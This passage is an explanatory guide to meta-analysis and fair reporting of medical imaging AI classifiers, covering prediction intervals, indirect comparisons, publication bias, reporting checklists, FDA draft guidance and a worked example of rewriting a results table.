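At a new hospital, the classifier could plausibly miss a third of pneumonias, though a reader who saw only the average and its confidence interval would expect it to miss 8% to 16%. Adding studies makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between hospitals. With 32 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval for average sensitivity would shrink to 0.87 to 0.91, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.72 to 0.96.

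The correlation is about −0.6 here, so hospitals with higher sensitivity tend to have lower specificity. For a hospital with a sensitivity of 0.95, the model predicts a specificity of about 0.84, below the average of 0.91.

Many meta-analyses report I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance within the studies can't explain. In this example, I² for sensitivity is about 93%. If each hospital had tested ten times as many patients, it would be about 99%, although the hospitals would differ no more than before. A hospital therefore can't use I² to judge how far its own result could be from the average.

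*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) pooled Dice scores from 15 studies of programs that outline tumours. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.871, with a confidence interval of 0.852 to 0.889, a prediction interval of 0.788 to 0.953, and an I² of 99.9%. The review recommends reading the average as a description of the published literature and using the prediction interval to anticipate the result of a new study.

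Older reviews often used weaker methods. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* (Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2021) covered 503 studies and pooled sensitivity and specificity separately. One of its confidence intervals for sensitivity ran from 0.749 to 1.066, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

Reviews of other medical tests have the same problem. Takwoingi (2016), in *Meta-analytic approaches for summarising and comparing the accuracy of medical tests*, examined 127 reviews that each covered at least two medical tests. Of the 53 that formally compared the tests' accuracy, only 18 used a joint model, while 19 pooled each test separately and then compared the averages. Thirteen of the 53 reviews included studies with different thresholds, and only six of those reviews clearly accounted for the differences. An average sensitivity over mixed thresholds doesn't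 apply to any particular threshold, so a summary ROC curve is more useful in such cases.

### Direct and indirect comparisons

In a direct comparison, reviewers pool studies that ran both classifiers on the same patients. In an indirect comparison, they pool the studies of each classifier separately and subtract one pooled accuracy from the other. The result then reflects differences between the two sets of studies as well as between the classifiers. If most of A's studies used healthy volunteers and most of B's used patients with other lung diseases, A will probably have the higher specificity even if the classifiers are equally good.

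*Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that reviewers of treatments would not accept this kind of comparison, but that it is common in reviews of tests because so few studies compare tests directly. Takwoingi found that only 31% of the 6,915 studies in 248 reviews evaluated more than one of the tests under review.

*Empirical evidence of the importance of comparative studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Takwoingi, Leeflang and Deeks, 2013) measured how often direct and indirect comparisons disagree, using 52 meta-analyses of pairs of tests for which both were possible. Takwoingi's thesis gives the full results. In 10 of the 52 (19%), the two comparisons ranked the tests in opposite orders. In 25 (48%), they differed more than twofold in the ratio of the tests' diagnostic odds ratios. The disagreement was statistically significant in 13, compared with the two or three expected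 by chance.

One reversal involved two ways of examining oesophageal cancer, endoscopic ultrasound and PET scans. The table shows the ultrasound result minus the PET result, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Studies of one method only | Studies of both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in sensitivity | 4 (−11 to 20) | −14 (−29 to 1) |
| Difference in specificity | 17 (2 to 32) | −3 (−15 to 10) |

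Readers would choose ultrasound based on the indirect comparison, but probably PET based on the direct one. The direct result is also uncertain, because only three studies tested both methods.

Takwoingi gives an example of how indirect comparisons can go wrong. In a review of scans for blocked heart arteries, nearly all the CT studies assessed every segment of the arteries, while most of the MRI studies assessed only the segments nearest the heart. The pooled results for CT and MRI therefore measured accuracy on different tasks.

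The 52 meta-analyses don't prove that the indirect comparisons were wrong, because studies that test two methods may also differ from other studies in their date or patients. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, point out that such studies may include unusual patients who would not normally have both tests. But a direct comparison uses the same patients for both methods, so variation between studies, as indicated by I² and other signs, affects the difference between the methods less.

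Takwoingi also found no consistent direction of error. In the 27 meta-analyses with a clearly newer and a clearly older test, indirect comparisons favoured the newer test by a factor of 1.15, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.64. A reader therefore can't correct an indirect comparison by subtracting a standard amount. The study covered scans, laboratory tests and questionnaires, so its percentages may not apply to image classifiers. But rival classifiers often differ by only a point or two, and small differences take less bias to reverse than large ones.

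### Using a common comparator

An indirect comparison is stronger if both sets of studies also tested a third classifier, C. Suppose one study reports a sensitivity of 0.90 for A and 0.80 for C, and another reports 0.85 for B and 0.70 for C. A has the higher sensitivity, but its lead over C is 0.10 and B's is 0.15, so the comparison through C puts B ahead of A by 0.05.

Comparing classifiers through C relies on two assumptions. C must be the same in both studies, including its version and threshold, and each classifier's lead over C must not depend on the patients, scanners or labels. If A's lead over C is 0.10 on severe pneumonia but 0.20 on mild pneumonia, the result depends on the mix of cases in the first study. The choice of scale also matters, because a rise from 0.70 to 0.85 is larger in percentage points than a rise from 0.80 to 0.90, but both multiply the odds by a similar factor.

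The difference between A and B also carries the uncertainty of both studies. If each lead over C has a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of the difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042, and the interval for B's lead over A is −0.03 to 0.13.

Papers on image classifiers often lack a common comparator even when they appear to share one. If two teams report results for DenseNet-121 but each trained its own copy, they tested two different classifiers. Radiologists are a common comparator only if the same ones took part in both studies. A commercial product with a fixed version and threshold is a better choice.

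Reviewers can also combine direct and indirect evidence in one model. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* argues that this can settle a question when direct comparisons alone are inconclusive. Reviewers should still show the two kinds of evidence separately, so that readers can see whether the two agree.

### Reviews of external tests

Reviews can also show how much accuracy usually changes when a classifier is tested on images from elsewhere. The best-known is *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022). According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, it covered 86 algorithms and found that 70 (81%) did worse on external images than on internal ones. The drop was at least modest for 42 (49%) and substantial, meaning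 an AUC at least 0.10 lower, for 21 (24%).

If external images were no harder, about half of the algorithms would have done worse on them by chance, so 81% is strong evidence of a general drop. It is also better evidence than a comparison between papers, because it compares each algorithm with itself. It doesn't show what caused the drops, which could be leakage in the internal tests or any of the differences that experiments across hospitals have found.

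Some algorithms did better on external images, but Yu's team warns against taking this as proof that they generalise well. The largest improvement was on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very clear-cut examples.

A more recent review found smaller drops, but on much less evidence. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) included six studies of CT and MRI and reported a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. Only four of the studies gave an AUC for both tests. In a fifth, on neck fractures, sensitivity hardly changed but specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The review reports lower performance in all six studies, but its table shows specificity rising in two of them. It also lists a study of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, as detecting prostate cancer. The median of 0.03 is therefore too uncertain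 to use as a correction.

Most studies still have no external test. Brak and colleagues found one in only 40 of 213 studies of brain tumour MRI (18.8%), and most of those 40 tested on another public dataset instead of on patients from a separate hospital. About 30% of the 213 studies used collections from Kaggle, including the overlapping Nickparvar and SARTAJ sets, so some of the external tests may include images from the training data. The mean AUC of the classification studies was 0.960, but a hospital can't use an average over such datasets to predict how well a classifier will perform on its own patients.

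Testing one classifier on both internal and external images is more informative than comparing studies that have an external test with studies that don't. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, found a specificity of 0.94 in nine studies with external validation and 0.91 in five without. The difference was not significant, but the interval for the five studies ran from 0.76 to 0.97, so a large difference is still possible. The two groups also tested different classifiers.

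### Missing studies and the size of the sample

A meta-analysis can include only the results that researchers publish. If teams tend to publish high accuracies and abandon projects with low ones, the pooled average will be too high. This publication bias affects small studies most because their results vary more by chance.

Suppose every classifier for some task has a true accuracy of 0.80, and teams publish only if they measure at least 0.85. With 40 test patients, 29% of teams would reach 0.85 by luck, and their published accuracies would average 0.87. With 400 test patients, fewer than 1% would reach it. If teams with large test sets published every result, published accuracy would fall from 0.87 to 0.80 as test sets grew, even though all the classifiers were equally good.

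Varoquaux and Cheplygina found a similar pattern in 478 studies, compiled from six reviews, of classifiers that use brain images to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or predict who will develop it. Studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. Publication bias could explain this, but so could the greater variety of patients and scanners in large studies, or leakage in small ones. Later studies improved on earlier ones at large sample sizes, so the field was making progress that a plot of accuracy against sample size would not show.

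Reviewers often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its standard error. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot is lopsided. But the standard error of an accuracy depends on the accuracy itself. With 100 test cases, it is 0.022 at an accuracy of 0.95 and 0.040 at 0.80, so the plot can be lopsided even when no study is missing.

Brak and colleagues found a lopsided funnel plot (p = 0.003), in which the more precise studies had the higher Dice scores. If small studies with poor results were missing, the less precise studies would normally have the higher scores. Brak and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor rule out publication bias. They could pool only 15 of the 61 studies that gave a Dice score, because the others did not report both the standard deviation and the sample size that the calculation needed.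 The mean over all 61 was 0.893, slightly above the pooled 0.871.

### Whether pooling is worth doing

*Proportional odds ratio model for comparison of diagnostic tests in meta-analysis* accepts that comparing tests across studies is a weak design, but argues that a meta-analysis can still be useful because it is faster than a large new study, shows how much results vary, and can link tests that no single study has compared. A hospital that must choose software this year may do better with a cautious indirect comparison than with the vendors' brochures.

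The case against pooling is that a meta-analysis can make bad evidence look precise. If leakage raises accuracy by 0.05 in every study, including more studies only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Trials of a drug also usually test the same drug, whereas "deep learning for diabetic retinopathy" covers dozens of networks with different training data and thresholds. Aggarwal and colleagues' pooled AUC of 0.939 for that task therefore does not describe the performance of any single product that a clinic could buy.

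Pooling is therefore most useful for one fixed product that several hospitals have tested at the same threshold, because the average and prediction interval then describe something a buyer can install. Pooling also suits questions about the field as a whole, such as how often accuracy falls on external images. It is a poor way to rank new methods, because the differences between studies are usually larger than the differences between the methods. Reviewers who have only studies of new methods can list the results side by side, with the patients, labels and risk of bias for each, without averaging them.

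## Report a result so that others can compare it

A third of the studies in the thyroid review could not be included in its meta-analysis because they reported too few counts. The researchers probably already had the counts and could have published them in one small table. Most of the other information needed for a comparison is similarly easy to publish.

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
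|---|---|
| Task, patients, image type and intended use | Check that two results concern the same scope |
| Patients and images left out at each step, with reasons | Treat unreadable and excluded cases the same way in both studies |
| Age, sex, severity, treatment and other diseases, separately for diseased and disease-free patients | Reweight both results to one case mix |
| Make, model and software version of each scanner, with results for each | Compare results from the same kind of machine |
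| Source of the labels, number of readers and how they settled disagreements | Match the reference standards or estimate the effect of label errors |
| List of the files in each part of the split, with a patient number for each | Test another classifier on the same images and search for leakage |
| Two-by-two table or confusion matrix | Calculate other metrics, and accuracy at another prevalence |
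| Threshold, the rule behind it and the images used to choose it | Apply the same rule to another classifier |
| Confidence intervals and the numbers of cases behind them | Judge how much of a difference could be chance |
| Separate results for each outside hospital | Estimate how much accuracy varies between hospitals |
| Score and label for every test case | Make a paired comparison at any threshold |

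A list of the files in each set is more useful than a phrase such as "random 80/20 split". Another team can reproduce the split from a published random seed, the number that starts the shuffling, only if it has the same files in the same order and compatible software. Authors can also list each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, so that others can confirm they have the same images.

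Publishing the scores for individual cases makes the most comparisons possible. If a paper comes with a spreadsheet that has one row per image in a public test set, another team can run its own classifier on those images and pair its scores with the published ones, even if the original classifier is not public.

Even without images, a row with a patient's exact age, scan date and rare disease could identify the patient. Authors can use random patient numbers and age bands, and leave out dates. If the hospital still won't release the rows, authors can publish a two-by-two table for each scanner and grade of severity. For any two classifiers they ran, they can also publish the four paired counts: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong.

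### Three reporting guidelines

Authors can choose from several reporting checklists. CLAIM (Tejani and colleagues) has 44 items for studies that use AI on medical images. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate models for predicting a diagnosis or outcome. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist for all kinds of diagnostic tests.

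| | CLAIM | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient flow | Flowchart | Numbers with and without the outcome, diagram optional | Diagram |
| Patients | Demographic and clinical characteristics | Characteristics for each data source | Characteristics, severity, and other diagnoses in disease-free patients |
| Scanners | Manufacturer and settings | No separate item | Manufacturer, model and settings |
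| Labels | Method, readers and their disagreements | Definition, assessors' qualifications, blinding | Method, rationale, blinding |
| Split | Established splits, separation by patient | How the team divided the data | Sample sizes for training, validation and testing |
| Threshold | No item | Method and rationale, in development studies only | Rationale, and whether the team fixed it in advance |
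| Counts | Confusion matrix | No item for the full table | Cross tabulation |
| Intervals | Yes | Yes, including in the abstract | Yes |
| External test | Results, or a reason for having none | Differences from the development data | Differences from the development data |
| Access | Software, model and data | Data, code and model | Data and code, and whether outputs are stored for audit |

CLAIM gives the strongest guidance of the three on splits. Tejani and colleagues tell authors who use public data to keep to established splits, and authors who share data to share their splits too. CLAIM has no item on the threshold. TRIPOD+AI has one, but only for papers that develop a model, so a team that tests someone else's classifier could complete the checklist without giving the threshold.

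STARD-AI fills that gap. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should define the threshold, justify it and state whether they chose it in advance. They should also report how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and what other diagnoses the disease-free patients had. Readers need both for reweighting. For a paper that introduces a classifier and reports its accuracy, CLAIM and STARD-AI together cover most of the information needed for a comparison.

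None of the three has an item on how many times the team scored models on the test set or whether it searched for duplicate images. None calls for publishing the score of every case, although STARD-AI comes close with its item on stored outputs. CLAIM calls for comparing the model with previously published ones but not for using the same test images, so an author could meet that item with a table of accuracies copied from other papers.

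These checklists do not seem to have been revised in 2026. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines, still listed the 2025 version of STARD-AI in July 2026 and the 2024 version of CLAIM, by Tejani and colleagues, in August.

### What the FDA recommends

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which AI products companies may sell as medical devices in the United States. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 7, 2025), covers what companies should submit. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft in October 2026.

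In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies keep test data away from the people who develop the model, and that the test data generally come from different sites than the development data. It says that a single test site is generally inadequate and that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It also recommends that companies describe the scanners, the patients and the severity of disease, and report results for subgroups. If clinicians supplied the labels, companies should state how many clinicians took part, what information they had and how much they disagreed.

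Results from three sites can reveal a large drop in accuracy at one of them, but they give little information about the range of accuracies to expect at other sites. The t value in the prediction interval formula is 12.7 with three sites, compared with 2.45 with eight, so an interval based on three sites would usually be too wide to use.

The FDA's draft guidance recommends that companies report confidence intervals with their performance estimates. André and colleagues call this a requirement, but guidance can't impose one by itself, and "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation unless the document cites a law or regulation. The recommendations also cover what companies send to the FDA, much of which buyers may never see. The draft includes a section on public summaries and an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model, which could make products easier to compare.

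### Do authors follow the checklists?

Tejani and colleagues describe adherence to the original CLAIM as variable, citing four studies that measured it in papers on prostate MRI, brain tumour MRI and knee imaging, and in the papers that had attracted the most public attention. The title of the prostate study refers to a "low rate of adherence". CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system, so a total score can mislead. A paper that omits its funding source loses as many points as one that omits how it split its data, but only the second omission affects a comparison.

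In the two surveys of 2023 conference papers described earlier, few classification papers backed their claims with a significance test. Almost no segmentation papers gave confidence intervals, even though CLAIM had been available since 2020.

There is little direct evidence that these checklists change what authors do. If papers that used a checklist are better reported, the reason may be that careful authors are more likely to use one. A stronger study would randomly require a checklist for some submitted papers and not others, then compare the published versions. The review *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that STARD-AI's length may discourage authors from using it and that its effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

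Authors can also fill in a checklist without supplying the information. The copy of the STARD-AI checklist cited above comes from a study that used sound recordings. It lists where in the paper to find the threshold, the cross tabulation and the intervals, but the entries for sample size, study protocol, data and code, and stored outputs are blank. A blank could mean that the information is missing or that the item doesn't apply. In the 2024 version of CLAIM, authors mark each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and Tejani and colleagues encourage them to explain each "no" or "not applicable".

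### A badly designed study can be fully reported

A study can follow a reporting checklist and still test its model unfairly. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. To judge quality, they refer readers to PROBAST and its AI version, PROBAST+AI.

CLAIM calls for using established splits and keeping each patient's images in one part of the data. Authors can't do both with the Nickparvar brain MRI collection, because its official split puts some patients' images in both the training and test sets. In SARTAJ, another brain MRI collection, Vangala and colleagues found that 22.3% of the official test images were exact copies of training files. Accuracy on either official split is therefore poor evidence of how a classifier would perform on new patients, even if a team describes the split perfectly and publishes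 every count.

Vangala's team could find the problem only because the images and splits were public. If the dataset had been private and there had been no file list, readers would have had to trust the authors. The team released lists of the affected files, the patient identifiers it had recovered and splits without duplicates. The team wants authors to report such checks beside accuracy, including a test of whether the diagnosis can be predicted from file properties alone.

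### Rewriting a results table

Suppose a team has developed a new pneumonia classifier and wants to compare it with classifiers A and B and with another, classifier D. All the numbers are invented. The first draft of the paper has this table:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.940 |
| Classifier D | 0.935 |
| Classifier B | 0.920 |
| **New classifier** | **0.950** |

The team measured only the last accuracy and copied the other three from earlier papers. The bold type suggests that the new classifier is the most accurate, but the four classifiers were never tested on the same images.

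The team then obtains A and B from their developers and runs all three classifiers on 600 X-rays, one per patient, from a hospital that supplied no training images for any of them. Each classifier keeps its original threshold. D's developers won't release it, so only its published accuracy is available. The new table ranks the three classifiers that the team ran:

| Rank by accuracy | Classifier | Source of result | Test set | Labels | Accuracy (95% interval) |
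|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New classifier | Run by the team | 600 X-rays, 120 with pneumonia | Three radiologists | 0.950 (0.930 to 0.965) |
| 2 | Classifier B | Run by the team | Same 600 X-rays | Three radiologists | 0.928 (0.905 to 0.946) |
| 3 | Classifier A | Run by the team | Same 600 X-rays | Three radiologists | 0.893 (0.866 to 0.916) |
| – | Classifier A | Copied from study A | 500 X-rays, 50 with pneumonia | Report text | 0.940 (0.916 to 0.958) |
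| – | Classifier D | Copied from its paper | 200 X-rays, 100 with pneumonia | Report text | 0.935 (0.892 to 0.962) |
| – | Classifier B | Copied from study B | 400 X-rays, 160 with pneumonia | Three radiologists | 0.920 (0.889 to 0.943) |

Classifier A scored higher than B in the copied results but lower on the shared test. If the 600 X-rays had come from the hospital where the team trained its own classifier, the team would need to state this in the table, because the test would be internal for the new classifier and external for the other two.

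The team should also publish the counts, and the interval for each difference:

| Classifier | Pneumonias found | False alarms | New classifier's lead in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 105 of 120 | 15 of 480 | – |
| Classifier B | 108 of 120 | 31 of 480 | 0.022 (0.004 to 0.040) |
| Classifier A | 70 of 120 | 14 of 480 | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.080) |

The intervals for the differences come from paired counts. The new classifier alone was right on 22 images, and B alone was right on 9. The new classifier raised 16 fewer false alarms than B but missed three more cases of pneumonia. Their balanced accuracies are almost equal, at 0.922 for the new classifier and 0.918 for B. With the same sensitivities and specificities, B would be more accurate if more than 57% of the patients had pneumonia. The team should therefore choose the metric for ranking the classifiers before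 it sees the results.

Some published papers already keep copied results out of the ranking, including the study of the Faridpur eye photographs. In their study of children's X-rays, Vangala and colleagues list two copied accuracies, 0.937 and 0.988, above their own results and warn readers not to treat the table as a ranking. Both copied results came from pooled images, while Vangala's team used the official test set. The team's own two rows give the accuracy (0.858) and balanced accuracy (0.811) of the same network, ViT-B/16.

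### Wording the claim

The team can claim that its classifier is more accurate than B on the test they shared, as long as it names the test and gives the difference:

> On the same 600 X-rays from one hospital, the new classifier was more accurate than classifier B (0.950 and 0.928, difference 0.022, 95% interval 0.004 to 0.040). It raised 16 fewer false alarms and missed three more pneumonias.

"Outperforms classifier B" would be too broad, because it leaves out the hospital, the metric and the extra missed cases.

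The new classifier and D had similar accuracies on different test sets. If both studies had the same task and metric, and neither had known leakage, the team could write:

> The new classifier had an accuracy of 0.950 at a hospital where 20% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. Classifier D had a reported accuracy of 0.935 on a test set where 50% of the X-rays did. The patients and labels also differed, so these results do not show whether either classifier is more accurate.

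Some results don't belong in a comparison at all. The authors should then name the reason, so that readers don't suspect them of leaving out a strong rival:

> We do not compare our result with the published accuracy of 0.940 for classifier A, because that study split its data by image, so images from the same patient may be in both the training and test sets.

Vangala and colleagues make cautious claims from their own X-ray study. They conclude that, under their protocol, modern pretrained networks separate the two released labels well on the official test set. They do not claim that any of the networks would work at other hospitals or help patients. They also decline to rank networks with similar scores. That is sensible for the top three, whose AUCs were within 0.005 of each other, but less so for the whole group, whose AUCs varied much more.

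### Advice for reviewers

Reviewers can start with the results table and ask which rows come from the same test. Authors should label copied results as such and leave them out of the ranking. Reviewers can then ask for items that need no new experiments, such as the confusion matrix, the file list, the threshold rule and the paired counts for any classifiers the authors ran themselves. Reviewers can also rebuild the two-by-two table to check that the figures agree.

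The checklist entries on the split, the labels and the threshold are worth verifying against the paper, since an error in any of them can reverse a ranking. For example, an author can mark "yes" for the split because the paper gives its percentages, even though it never states whether the same patients appear in more than one part of the split.

Rerunning a rival classifier takes more work and is sometimes impossible. It is reasonable to ask authors to do it if the rival is available and the paper's main claim is that the new classifier is better. If nobody can obtain the rival, the authors can still report their result without claiming that their classifier is better.

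### Reading only the abstract

An abstract that follows the guidelines contains enough for a rough check. Collins and colleagues ask for the number of participants, the number who had the outcome, and performance with confidence intervals. Tejani and colleagues ask for the sources of the data and whether the authors split it by patient or by image. But neither abstract checklist covers the threshold, and many abstracts leave out much of the rest.

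Suppose an abstract reports "an accuracy of 0.95 on 600 chest X-rays, outperforming existing methods". A reader can calculate the 95% confidence interval, 0.930 to 0.965, but can't tell how many of the X-rays showed pneumonia. If 5% did, a program that called every image negative would also have an accuracy of 0.95. The reader should also assume that the accuracies of the existing methods come from earlier papers, unless the abstract states that those methods were run on the same images. The abstract may be a reason to read the paper, but it doesn't give enough information to rank the classifier.

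Even a detailed abstract can be wrong. The abstract of the children's X-ray study understates the spread of AUCs between networks, and the abstract by Kundu's team gives a doubtful sensitivity. A reader who plans to cite a figure or choose a product based on it should first check the figure against the results table.
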